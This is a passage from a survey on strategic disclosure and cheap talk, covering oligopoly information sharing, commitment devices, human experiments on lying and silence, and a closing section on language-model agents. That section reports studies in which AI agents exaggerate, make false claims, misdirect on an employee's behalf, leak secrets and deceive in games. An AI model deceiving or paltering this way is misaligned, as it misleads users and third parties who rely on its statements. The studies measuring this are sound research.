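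Row might prefer to share only part of what he learns. At p = 1/4, he could commit to a test that every type U passes and two-thirds of type D pass. After a pass, Column puts the probability of type U at exactly 1/3. If she then plays L, Row averages 2.5, while she gets no more than she would without the test. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to a public test but can secretly run more and show only the results he likes. If he could benefit from this, and the receiver is unsure enough how many extra tests he can run, he can't get the full value of his commitment.

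Economists have studied advance agreements mostly between competing firms, which might share information through a trade association. Whether a firm wants to do so depends on what the firms compete on and what the information is about:

| | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain demand, common to both** | Conceal | Share |
| **Uncertain own costs** | Share | Conceal |

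Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, established the results in the top row for two firms whose products are substitutes, and showed that they reverse for complements. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that firms choosing quantities share no information about demand, however closely their private signals are correlated. She covered costs in another paper the next year. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, put all four cases into one model and explained the pattern.

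An example with made-up numbers shows why the answer flips. Two firms sell the same good, and its price is A minus their total output. In the demand case, A is 15 or 9 with equal probability, only firm 1 knows which, and production is free. In the cost case, A is always 15, firm 2's cost is 3 per unit, and firm 1's is 0 or 6, which only firm 1 knows. Firm 1's profit works out as the square of its output:

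| | Output in good times | Output in bad times | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 conceals (either case) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 18.25 |
| Firm 1 shares news about demand | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Firm 1 shares its cost | 6 | 2 | 20 |

Average output is 4 in every row, and profit is the square of output, so firm 1 earns a higher average profit when its output varies more. If firm 1 tells firm 2 that demand is high, firm 2 expands too and takes some of the benefit. If firm 1 tells firm 2 that its own cost is low, firm 2 expects firm 1 to produce more and cuts back, so firm 1 can expand further.

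When firms compete on price, the value of disclosure to a firm depends on how much its margin varies. If the firm reveals that demand is high, its rival charges more, which lets the firm raise its own price further. If the firm reveals that its cost is low, the rival expects it to cut its price and charges less in response, which reduces the firm's margin.

These are each firm's choices when it decides alone. When firms choose quantities and their products are different enough, Darrough shows that both would earn more if both shared their information about demand, although each prefers to conceal its own. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and she suggests that a regulator that can penalize firms could resolve it. In *Information sharing in oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri describe another solution, in which a firm that doesn't share loses access to what the others share. The more firms there are,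 the more distinct their products must be for this arrangement to be profitable. When firms choose prices and the information is about costs, even a binding agreement to share would make the firms in Darrough's model worse off.

When firms decide whether to disclose also matters. If they decide only after they have learned something, rivals can draw conclusions from their silence. Firms that choose quantities would then disclose nearly everything they know about demand, even though they would have committed beforehand to concealing it, so an agreement to keep quiet also needs to be enforced.

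### When nobody can check the reports

All these results assume that firms can conceal information but can't misreport it. Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, dropped this assumption for firms that choose quantities and know their own costs. Every firm then wants to claim the lowest possible cost, so that its rivals produce less. In the example, a high-cost firm 1 raises its profit from 4 to 9 if it convinces firm 2 that its cost is low. Firm 2 therefore has no reason to believe firm 1's claim, and the gain from sharing disappears.

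Ziv's remedy is to make firms pay to claim low costs. A low-cost firm gains 11 when its rival believes it has low costs rather than high ones, and a high-cost firm gains only 5. If claiming low costs requires burning slightly more than 5, only a low-cost firm will do it. But firm 1 then earns about 17.5 on average, less than the 18.25 it gets by concealing. Ziv found that the benefits of sharing exceed the cost of such signals in some cases but not others. Firms can reduce the cost considerably by paying each other instead of burning the money.

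Goltsman and Pavlov use a mediator instead. They show that cheap talk between two such firms conveys nothing, however many rounds they fix in advance, unless some firms have costs so high that they would always shut down. In their example, each firm has low or high costs, and a low-cost firm always produces at full capacity. Both firms report privately to the mediator, who makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm that claims to have low costs still makes its rival produce less, but it no longer learns what the rival will do. If capacity is 0.9 in their units, honesty is best as long as each firm has at least a 63% chance of having low costs.

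This needs a mediator whom both firms trust, and speakers who want to learn something in return. Row has nothing to learn from Column, so it wouldn't work on him. Regulators may also object, because exchanging information can help firms collude at consumers' expense.

### Disclosing only to those who commit

Sometimes an agent would reveal a secret if it knew how the other side would use it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 can accept or fight. If country 1 thinks that country 2's army is probably weak, a strong country 2 ends up fighting. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which country 1 could then attack. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the countries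 go to war.

Country 2 could safely admit the inspectors if country 1 had committed to a fair division and to leaving the weak point alone. In the model, each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices before it discloses anything or acts. In the simplest version, if all the devices are identical, each one discloses its owner's type and plays an agreed action. If one player submits a different device, the others share their types with each other, tell that player nothing, and punish him.

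DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome in which each type of each player expects at least what he could get while the others punished him. This includes every efficient outcome, where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In Forges's earlier work, players could commit but couldn't verify each other's types, so the theorem had to exclude outcomes in which someone would gain by misreporting his type.

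In the two-type game, the commitments can make disclosure unnecessary. When type D tells the truth, the players end up at (D, R) and get 1 each, although (U, L) would give them 2 each. With these devices, Row can commit to U on condition that Column commits to L, and Column can commit to L on condition that Row commits to U. Column then gets 2 whatever Row's type, and her threat to play R keeps either type from backing out. But at p = 1/2, type D gets 3 by staying silent if there are no devices, so he might not welcome them. The theorem also allows many other outcomes, and the players still have to settle on one.

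Devices that cooperate only with exact copies are fragile, since two programs could behave identically and still fail to cooperate with each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt an algorithm by Caspar Oesterheld for the prisoner's dilemma. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program does against it. The simulated program may start another simulation, but the chain eventually stops because each step has probability ε of ending it.

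In their version, "cooperate" means disclosing one's type and playing the agreed action:

1. The program simulates the others to see whether they would disclose.
2. If they all would, it checks whether they would also play their agreed actions. If so, it plays its own, and otherwise it punishes.
3. It discloses to another program only if that program discloses in return and acts as agreed, or joins in punishing someone who hasn't.
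4. With a small probability, it cooperates without these checks. With several players, the number of simulations would otherwise grow at each step, so all programs use a shared random signal to stop together.

The unconditional step makes the program slightly exploitable. If the highest payoff in the game is 3 and ε is 1%, a player can gain at most about 0.06 by submitting a different program. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the two-player version is very similar to Oesterheld's program, except that it uses the harshest punishment instead of defection.

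The theorem requires provable disclosures. Agents must also show that the code they share is the code that controls them, but sharing it might reveal the secret before the other side has committed. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they read each other's code and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough for this. Separately trained neural networks might not be able to read each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

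### Choosing a rule

Since each change addresses a different reason for not telling the truth, an analyst can choose among them as follows:

1. Work out what each type gains by lying and by keeping quiet. If lying is the problem and someone can check claims afterwards, set the expected fine above the largest gain. Fine silence only if the auditor can tell what the agent knew.
2. If the fine can't be that large, calculate the listener's best commitment, and check whether blurring the messages would achieve the same. If speakers have evidence and all want the same thing from her, expect commitment to add little.
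3. If the agents can bind themselves before they learn anything, compare their average payoffs with and without sharing. Then ask who will verify the reports, because a firm that gains from honest sharing may gain even more by misreporting.
4. If an agent keeps quiet because he fears how the other side would use the information, make disclosure conditional on the other side's commitments. If the agents can't verify each other's types or code, consider a mediator who passes on only part of what each tells him.

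## Testing the predictions on human players

In the two-type game at p = 1/2, type D gets 3 from silence if Column takes messages literally, and 1 if Column follows the elimination to its end. An analyst deciding whether an audit or a disclosure rule is worth its cost needs to know which of these two Columns is more realistic. Experiments can help because the experimenter designs the game and knows what each model predicts.

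The experimenter has to fix the payoffs, what speakers can prove, and what listeners know. Payoffs are the hardest to control because participants may care about honesty or each other as well as the money they are paid. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, checked for concern about others by telling participants whether the current round counted towards the other side's pay. People who are honest out of kindness should be more honest in the rounds that count.

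Making messages provable is simpler, since the software can offer speakers only true ones. But the listener must also know that the speaker has information and could have shown it. Otherwise, she has no reason to distrust silence. Li and Schipper describe a 1991 market experiment by King and Wallin in which sellers moved towards full disclosure, except when buyers didn't know the sellers' options or sellers had many options. Many experimenters also pair participants with someone new each round, so that nobody tells the truth just to build a reputation.

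### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a very simple game. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver wants the guess to be accurate, while the sender wants it to be high. Participants played 45 rounds, changing partners and roles.

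If unravelling were complete, only senders with a 1 would stay silent. According to Li and Schipper's summary of an earlier version, senders reported a 4 or 5 in 95% of cases and a 3 in more than 80%, but reported a 2 in only 43%. A sender gains by hiding a 2 only if the receiver responds to silence by guessing higher than 2. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. The main mistake was therefore that many receivers were not sceptical enough, and senders took advantage of this.

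Receivers would also have been mistaken to adopt full scepticism and always assume that a silent sender had a 1, because the actual senders didn't behave like ideal ones. If we assume that everyone with a 1 kept quiet, and a fifth of those with a 3, the average number held by silent senders was about 1.7.

Receivers became more sceptical with repeated feedback between rounds, and play moved towards full disclosure. Outside the laboratory, a buyer who never learns what a silent seller was hiding can't correct her mistake.

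Film distributors usually show films to critics before release, but sometimes they don't, which audiences could take as a bad sign. In a field study of 1,303 widely released films, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that those that opened without reviews earned roughly 10 to 30% more at the US box office than otherwise similar films. Fans also tended to be disappointed by them. An earlier version of the study found no such advantage abroad or in DVD sales, where people could read reviews before buying. This fits the idea that some filmgoers don't infer low quality from missing reviews. But distributors choose which films to withhold, perhaps using information that the researchers lack, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

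Speakers can also hide bad news in a vague statement. Li and Schipper describe an experiment by Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann that compared senders who could be vague with senders who had to be either precise or silent. Senders who couldn't be vague disclosed less, but what they disclosed was more precise, which especially helped naive receivers. A rule against vagueness can therefore be useful even though theory predicts full unravelling without it.

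### When speakers want different things

In those experiments every sender wants to look as good as possible. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018) varied the senders' incentives by having participants play games that differed in which types wanted to pass for which others. In some games these wishes formed a cycle, which in theory makes full disclosure harder to sustain.

*An experimental investigation of communication with evidence*, a conference abstract from an early stage of this work, reports that receivers did better in games without cycles and when messages were more precise. Receivers tended to be sceptical of vague messages in the games without cycles, and became more so over time. Senders disclosed everything in all the games if their interests matched the receiver's, while other senders tended to be vague.

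Hagenbach and Perez-Richet could explain most of this by repeatedly removing *obviously dominated* strategies. A strategy is obviously dominated if its best possible result is no better than the worst possible result of some alternative. Players can notice this without working out which reply goes with which case, so it is easier to spot than ordinary dominance.

Row's choice of message in the two-type game passes this test. Suppose both types play their dominant actions and Column responds correctly to proofs. Type U gets 3 for certain from proof and at most 3 from silence. Type D gets 1 from proof and at least 1 from silence. Neither type has to think hard about how Column reads silence, so we can expect the prediction to be more accurate for Row than for Column, who has to work out what Row's silence means.

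### How many rounds people carry out

Li and Schipper ran an experiment to measure how deeply people reason in this way. They recruited 372 participants at the University of California, Davis, to play 30 rounds of the game in which a seller names a set of quality levels that includes the true one. Half played with four levels throughout. The others played 15 rounds with two levels and then 15 with four. Partners changed every round, and the computer assigned the roles of seller and buyer.

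The table shows how often play unravelled completely, meaning that the lowest quality the seller named was the true one and the buyer bought exactly that many units:

| | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels throughout | 68% | 84% |
| Two levels, then four | 73% | 69% |

Random choices would have given 12% with four levels and 19% with two, so the theory does well. Practice helped people who played the same game throughout, but those who switched from two levels to four reached 69%, about the same as beginners in the other group.

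The elimination takes seven levels of reasoning with four qualities and only three with two, yet the two games' rates of unravelling differed by only about 5 percentage points, no more than we would expect from random choices. If each extra level were a serious obstacle, the smaller game should have unravelled far more often. The number of rounds a solution needs is therefore a poor guide to how hard people will find a game.

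Li and Schipper also assigned each player the highest level of reasoning consistent with the player's choice. In the first round with four qualities, 51% of sellers and 57% of buyers were assigned the top level, whereas level-k experiments rarely find anyone at level 4 or above. However, this method can overstate how many levels of reasoning a player used. A buyer who sees "4" and buys four units needs one level but counts as level 7, and a seller who proves quality 4 needs two levels but counts as level 6.

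The results are more mixed under a stricter count. Among participants who always played with four qualities, 62% made choices consistent with the highest level at least 87% of the time as buyers, but only 15% did so as sellers. Part of this gap may come from choices that did not hurt the sellers, because a low-quality seller who expects a sceptical buyer loses nothing by naming his quality exactly, even though iterated elimination rules out that choice.

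Buyers may have scored high simply by assuming the worst about every vague message, which leads to buying the predicted quantity without working through any rounds of elimination. The failure to transfer learning is some evidence against this explanation, since people who had learned such a rule with two qualities could have applied it directly to four.

With two qualities, 76% of sellers chose the predicted message in the first round. Guessing at random between the two available messages would give 50%. If sellers either reasoned their way to the predicted message or chose at random, about half of them must have reasoned.

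The numbers are lower when disclosure is costly. Li and Schipper report an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which participants played workers who could pay to reveal their productivity. Workers, especially the less productive ones, revealed it less often than equilibrium predicts. In a later version, about 30% of participants were naive and 25% reasoned at level 4 or higher, with levels 2 and 3 the most common.

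### Why people tell more truth than predicted

When players can't prove their claims, they reveal more than equilibrium predicts. Cai and Wang (2006) ran a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with five possible states and biases of different sizes. Senders revealed less when their bias was larger, as predicted. But their messages conveyed more information than in the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more. Even when the bias was so large that only babbling was an equilibrium, messages conveyed some information.

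One explanation is that people dislike lying, or dislike the harm it does. Gneezy (2005) separated these motives with a simple game. The sender knew how two options would divide some money. He told the receiver which one would earn her more, and she then chose. She never learned the amounts, so she couldn't work out whether he had a reason to lie. Other participants chose between the same two divisions directly, without having to say anything false:

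| Sender's gain from the lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Chose the selfish division directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Senders lied less when the lie did more harm for the same gain, but the last column shows that fewer people wanted the selfish division in that case anyway. Dividing the share who lied by the share who wanted the result gives 55%, 40% and 58%. Hurkens and Kartik argued in 2009 that the data fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome. On either account, a model that includes only money would predict too many lies.

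People are often honest even when a lie harms no other participant. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies in which people privately observed an outcome, such as a die roll, and earned more money for reporting a higher number. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The researchers attribute this to people wanting both to be honest and to appear honest.

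It would be natural to carry this dislike of lying over to games with a listener, but Lafky and colleagues found little support for doing so. In their main game, the sender sees a colour, blue or green, with equal probability. He can say that it is blue, that it is green, or that it is one or the other. The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. The sender's payoff comes first:

| Receiver's choice | Sender saw blue | Sender saw green |
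|---|---|---|
| **X** | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| **Y** | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| **Z** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

If the receiver believed claims about the colour, a sender who saw green would say "blue" to get 30 instead of 10. So in equilibrium the receiver learns nothing and always plays Z.

The 240 participants were students in Hong Kong, and 160 of them made these decisions in teams of two. Before choosing, teammates sent each other their predictions and reasons, and the computer then carried out one teammate's choice. Both teammates therefore had a reason to explain themselves properly, and their messages gave the researchers a record of their thinking.

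Receivers in the teams averaged 57.6, significantly more than the 50 that equilibrium predicts. Senders who saw blue said so 93% of the time. Among those who saw green, only 4% said so, 43% lied, and 53% withheld the colour by sending the vague message.

Most of these true messages seem to have had little to do with honesty. In 65% of cases, senders expected receivers to believe "blue" and to answer the vague message with Z. A sender who sees green and expects this gets 50 from being vague and 30 from lying, so he does better by withholding. Overall, 85% of messages maximized the sender's payoff given his expectations. Coders found a concern with payoffs in 95% of the written explanations and a wish to be truthful in 6%. Senders were no more honest in the rounds that counted for the receiver, although the researchers accept that kindness might matter more with larger payoffs.

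Receivers made much the same mistake as in the silence experiment. When the message was vague, the colour was green 92% of the time, so choosing Y would have earned a receiver about 74 on average. Almost half chose Z instead and got 50.

The same people also did a private reporting task, in which they rolled two dice, reported the lower number, and received more money for a higher report. They took about 70% of the available gain, so they lied much more than the average in Abeler and colleagues' data. This task came after two rounds each of two strategic games, which may have made them more willing to lie. Those who reported honestly were more likely to have sent true messages in the colour game (89% versus 75%), but the two groups differed most clearly in how often they had been vague. An aversion to outright lies seems to carry over between tasks to some extent, while a desire to tell the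 whole truth doesn't.

A sender may tell the truth in order to mislead. Sutter (2009) used Gneezy's game and also asked senders what they expected the receiver to do. A substantial share told the truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it. An experimenter who looked only at the messages would count these senders as honest, so measuring honesty requires asking about expectations too.

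### Changing what senders can prove and commit to

Experiments that change the rules test whether people respond as the models predict. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied whether messages were verifiable and how firmly the sender could commit to a plan for sending them. The sender wanted the receiver to guess that a ball was red, although it was more likely to be blue. He chose his plan before seeing the ball, and with some probability he could revise it afterwards. A lower probability meant a stronger commitment.

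The two-type game at p = 1/4 shows why commitment should have opposite effects under the two rules. With cheap talk, Row can commit to the test from the previous section, which every type U and two-thirds of type D pass. With provable messages he can do the same by having type U always stay silent and type D prove his type a third of the time. The predictions are:

| | Row cannot commit | Row commits fully |
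|---|---|---|
| **Provable messages** | Column always learns Row's type | She identifies only a third of type D |
| **Cheap talk** | Column learns nothing | She identifies only a third of type D |

Slides on the experiment by Fréchette (2017) report that, as predicted, commitment reduced the information conveyed when messages were verifiable and increased it when they weren't. But senders conveyed more than predicted when messages were verifiable and less when they weren't. In the published version, the researchers attribute this to some senders behaving as if they couldn't commit. A designer who makes claims verifiable may therefore help listeners more than the theory suggests.

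In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) found that evidence helped the receiver even when only one of the sender's two claims could be verified. They compared a game without verification to games where either the receiver or the sender chose which claim to verify.

### Announcing what one will do

Experiments on the stag hunt give some support to both Farrell and Aumann. Charness (2000) let one player announce an action in a game like Aumann's. Players mostly reached the efficient outcome when the speaker sent the message before choosing, but reached it much less reliably when the speaker had to choose first. Farrell suggested that timing would make this difference, and Schlag and Vida's model predicts it.

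Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) had both players send messages and varied the payoffs. In one game, playing safe earned the same whatever the other player did. In the other, as in Aumann's example, playing safe earned more if the other player cooperated. Players moved towards the efficient outcome when they could talk, but their agreements were more fragile in the second game, as Aumann argued.

Ellingsen and Östling's model doesn't capture this difference. If we change Aumann's numbers so that playing safe always earns 7, players at every level in their model still send the same messages and make the same choices. A modeller can use the model to explain why messages help people coordinate, but should trust announcements less where speakers would gain from being believed whatever they plan to do.

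Lafky and colleagues also studied announcements in matching pennies. Senders expected receivers to believe them in 64% of cases and expected receivers to assume the opposite in 30%. Lo's language assumption rules out such reversals, and it looks safer in games like the stag hunt than in games of pure conflict. Only 6% of the senders' predictions matched equilibrium, where receivers ignore the message. Receivers still earned an average of 30.6, almost exactly the equilibrium payoff of 30, because different people's mistakes roughly cancelled out. An average that matches the theory therefore doesn't show that individuals reason as the theory assumes.

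### What a modeller should assume

For provable messages, it seems reasonable to assume that most speakers disclose good news and try to hide bad news. It is doubtful that all listeners take the next step and draw a conclusion from silence. Instead of choosing a single number of rounds for everyone, we can let a share s of Columns take this step while the rest draw no conclusion from silence.

At p = 1/2, type D then averages 3 − 2s from silence, compared with 1 from proof. If s is 0.7, he gets 1.6 and Column averages 1.35, between the 1 she gets if she is always literal and the 1.5 she gets if she never is. Type D does better by withholding as long as any listeners are literal. The value of s should be higher among listeners who have seen many similar cases and later learned the truth.

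Cheap talk calls for fewer rounds of elimination. A good starting point is a speaker who expects to be believed, and a mixture of listeners, some who believe him and some who expect him to exploit that belief. These would be levels 1 to 3 in the level-k models with an honest level 0. The analyst can then add an aversion to lying for some speakers, but should keep it separate from the assumption about reasoning. A lie gains nothing once the listener learns to be suspicious, but a speaker who hates lying may tell the truth even to someone who would believe anything.

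Players are systematically credulous about silence and vague statements, so the analyst should build this into the model instead of treating it as noise, and should model errors in probability separately. Guan (2024), in *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, measured receivers' beliefs at different stages of persuasion games. Mistakes about the sender's strategy and mistakes in updating on a signal were similar in size and largely unrelated. Someone who sees through a sender's motives may still miscalculate the odds, so a single measure of sophistication can't capture both abilities.

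### Students and small stakes

Average earnings were $17.48 in Li and Schipper's experiment and about $16 in the teams that Lafky and colleagues studied. In Abeler and colleagues' data, larger stakes made little difference to honesty, but experimental stakes are rarely large enough to change anyone's life. We can't infer from these experiments how people behave when a lie could save a company or end their career.

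The participants also weren't professionals. A used-car dealer has had years to find out which omissions work, and may have chosen the job partly because he doesn't mind making them. His customers may buy a car only once every few years, so experience could widen the gap between speakers and listeners. In the laboratory, both sides gain experience at the same rate. Li and Schipper had participants switch roles because this might help them reason about the other side, but most customers never work as dealers.

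Experiments also leave out much of what makes real communication hard to model. Participants know the possible states, the other side's payoffs and often the complete list of messages, and they rarely knowingly meet the same partner twice. Outside the lab, a listener may not know what the speaker could have told her. This was one of the conditions under which King and Wallin's sellers failed to disclose fully. So even the disclosure rates that participants reach after practice may be higher than those in markets where buyers don't know what to ask for.

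## Testing the predictions on AI agents

Researchers studied lying between trained agents before language models could play such games. Lewis and co-authors reported in 2017 that agents trained to bargain over items learned to feign interest in one they didn't want so they could concede it later. Noukhovitch and co-authors found in 2021 that agents whose interests partly conflict can still learn to communicate. Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained agents on Crawford and Sobel's game and found that messages tended to carry less information as the bias grew. Kramár and co-authors showed in 2022 that agents playing the board game Diplomacy can gain by breaking agreements, and that other agents can deter this by punishing them.

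Those agents learned by trial and error inside the game. Before it plays, a language model has been trained on a large amount of text, probably including Crawford and Sobel. Researchers usually describe the situation in a prompt, and the model replies in ordinary language. This setup is closer to how people now use AI agents, but makes it harder to tell what an agent is pursuing and why it said something false.

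### Lies and the conflict of interest

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents lie more as interests diverge by giving eight models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. The models ranged from GPT-4o to newer ones that reason before answering, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each knew the true number t, its own bias b and the payoffs, and sent one message. The prompt was neutral, told the model to maximize its payoff, or told it that accuracy and honesty were important.

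Every model reported t exactly when it had no bias, and typically reported t + b when it had a bias b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of t + b. The exaggeration therefore grew with the conflict of interest. Stressing honesty instead of payoffs made almost no difference.

The messages still revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. The table measures information on a scale from 0, where messages reveal nothing, to 1, where they show which twentieth of the range t is in. It leaves out one model, Llama 3.3, which often ignored the required format:

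| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full revelation | 1 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

By Sobel's definition, claiming that t is 0.62 when it is 0.5 is a lie, but it misleads only a listener who takes it at face value. A listener who knows the sender's bias subtracts 0.12 and learns t. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages using a statistical listener that had learned to make this correction, so exaggerating gained the AI agents nothing. The same exaggeration would have been the best possible message to a literal listener, who would have chosen exactly the action the sender wanted. The agents therefore behaved like the speakers in level-k models who expect to be believed.

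However, they may not have been lying. Most messages were bare numbers, and "0.62" could mean either that t is 0.62 or that the listener should choose 0.62. The second is a request, so it can't be false. To count lies, an experimenter needs messages with a fixed meaning, such as "I am type U".

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) uses a less abstract setting, a simulated company where personal agents arrange work for four employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take different tasks, one of which means working with Bob. Private messages show that both want to avoid him because of past harassment. The agents have no numerical payoffs, so they must work out from the messages what their employees want. They also have no instruction to deceive anyone.

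In one version, a colleague asks Alice to meet at 4pm, and then Bob proposes the same time for the first meeting on his task. When Alice wanted to avoid Bob's task, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as her agent, presented the colleague's request as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 5, used this excuse in at most 2 of 10 runs. When Alice did not want to avoid Bob, agents usually asked the colleague to move the meeting, so the excuse depended on having a motive.

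Neither experiment shows how the share of agents that lie depends on how much they would gain. Hasani Balyani and colleagues varied how far the sender exaggerates, while Taraz and colleagues only switched the motive on and off.

### Agents told to be discreet or honest

In *Trilemma*'s main experiment, a third agent repeatedly presses any agent that turns down a task for the real reason. Alice's agent can reveal it, refuse to explain, give in and take the task, or offer some other reason.

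Taraz and colleagues counted false claims separately from misdirection, in which an agent offers something true as if it were the real reason. For example, it is a false claim to say that Alice is well prepared for the other task, because she has privately said she isn't. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, with 140 agents at each of three levels of instruction about confidentiality:

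| | No instruction | Moderate instruction | Strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | 71% | 29% | 1% |
| Made a false claim | 21% | 29% | 28% |
| Misdirected without a false claim | 38% | 47% | 41% |
| Did neither | 38% | 20% | 21% |

The last three rows leave out agents that didn't try to avoid Bob. Telling agents to keep secrets worked, but it also made them more deceptive. An agent that is free to give the real reason has less need to give a different one. Agents told to keep the reason private could still have refused to explain, but most gave a misleading answer instead. At the moderate level, 41 agents made false claims, 66 only misdirected, and 28 did neither, mostly by declining to explain. The two closed models made false claims less often, in 4 of 20 agents for Claude Opus 5 and 2 of 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

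For five models, the researchers also added an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf. It did not reduce false claims or shift agents toward misdirection. With the instruction, 30 of 100 agents made false claims and 34 misdirected, compared with 28 and 38 without it. But the number of false claims that agents did not acknowledge as false in their written reasoning rose from 9 to 16. This may mean that the instruction discouraged agents from considering whether they were lying, though the researchers caution that the effect is small.

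So we can't treat an instruction to be honest as a truthfulness requirement. Limiting a model to true statements had more effect in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), where the model had to argue for a conspiracy theory. In 14.8% of conversations it didn't really argue for the theory. In the rest it had 64% as much effect on people's beliefs as the standard model without the constraint. It seems to have persuaded people by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which is paltering.

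Giving agents permission to lie also changes what they say. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game announce what they will do next turn and can attack each other. Permission to lie raised the share of false announcements from 44% to 65%, mostly because agents more often named one target and attacked another. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that bidding agents deceived in over 84% of cases even when the prompt didn't mention deception. When the prompt allowed it, GPT-5's deception density score rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but agents didn't win more often. The two papers' percentages aren't comparable, because one experiment checks announcements against later actions and the other judges the content of bids.

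*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew and so have a strong incentive to lie. The agents equivocated more than they lied, especially under social pressure, but equivocating rarely helped them win.

### Secrets that slip out

In the disclosure models, any player can withhold information, but language-model agents sometimes fail to. In the Chameleon game, every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a clue, and those who know the word try to show each other that they know it without revealing it to the chameleon. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) found that language models including Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed too much and won far less often than even trivial strategies would.

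In Spyfall, players try to hide a location from a spy. Six models in *SocialGym* (2026), including GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, said the location aloud in at least 19% of their games. A player other than the spy named it first in 11% to 78% of their games, depending on the model.

The leaks in *Trilemma* were subtler. Before posting, agents tended to check that a message didn't name Bob or any incident, but not what a reader could infer from it. A typical message, in a channel that Bob could read, was "the pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me". Many leaks happened when another agent asked a direct question or a deadline approached.

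An analyst therefore can't assume that an agent gains from what it discloses. An owner in type D's position can't count on a general instruction to keep quiet either, although the strong, specific instruction in *Trilemma* cut disclosure to 1%.

### How agents read silence

There is much less evidence about listeners. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models judge cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models received the evidence in three instalments, and large models changed their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires. But a fixed program presented the evidence and always showed all of it in the end, so the models never had to infer anything from evidence being withheld.

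*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closer with a game called MixTalk. In one example, the sender is a seller describing a used car to a buyer, who can pay to check some of its features. The researchers measure omissions separately from fabrication (false claims about features the buyer can check) and exaggeration (false claims about features the buyer can't check). Senders shifted between the three as the scope for checking changed.

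Mahmud and colleagues also measure a listener's *pessimism*, or how far her estimate of an unmentioned feature falls below that feature's average. A literal listener who treats each feature separately would score zero. It is hard to say how pessimistic she should be, because mentioning a feature costs the seller something, so he may leave out a good one. They also consider it impractical to calculate the equilibrium of their game.

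Some agents in *Trilemma* doubted the motives that others gave, so models can be suspicious of what they hear. But *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as weak at detecting deception. None of these experiments shows whether a model would respond correctly to silence in a game as simple as Jin and colleagues', where many human receivers weren't sceptical enough.

### Rounds of elimination

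Some small models fail even the first round of elimination. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play four games for ten rounds each. In one game, action A earns 5 or 3, depending on the other player, while B earns 1 or 0, so A strictly dominates B. Without messages, both players alternated between A and B in 591 of 600 Qwen 2.5 pairs, so they chose the dominated action about half the time.

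Players could also send each other a non-binding sentence before each round. This cut the rate at which players changed actions from 63.8% to 18.9%, averaged over all the games and models. It also made joint cooperation more common in every game, including the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. But the study measured how steadily agents acted, not whether they kept their word. Its stag hunt is also less risky than Aumann's, since cooperating is the better choice when the other player's chance of cooperating is above 1/3, compared with 7/8 in Aumann's game. These results provide little evidence about whether larger models can eliminate dominated actions.

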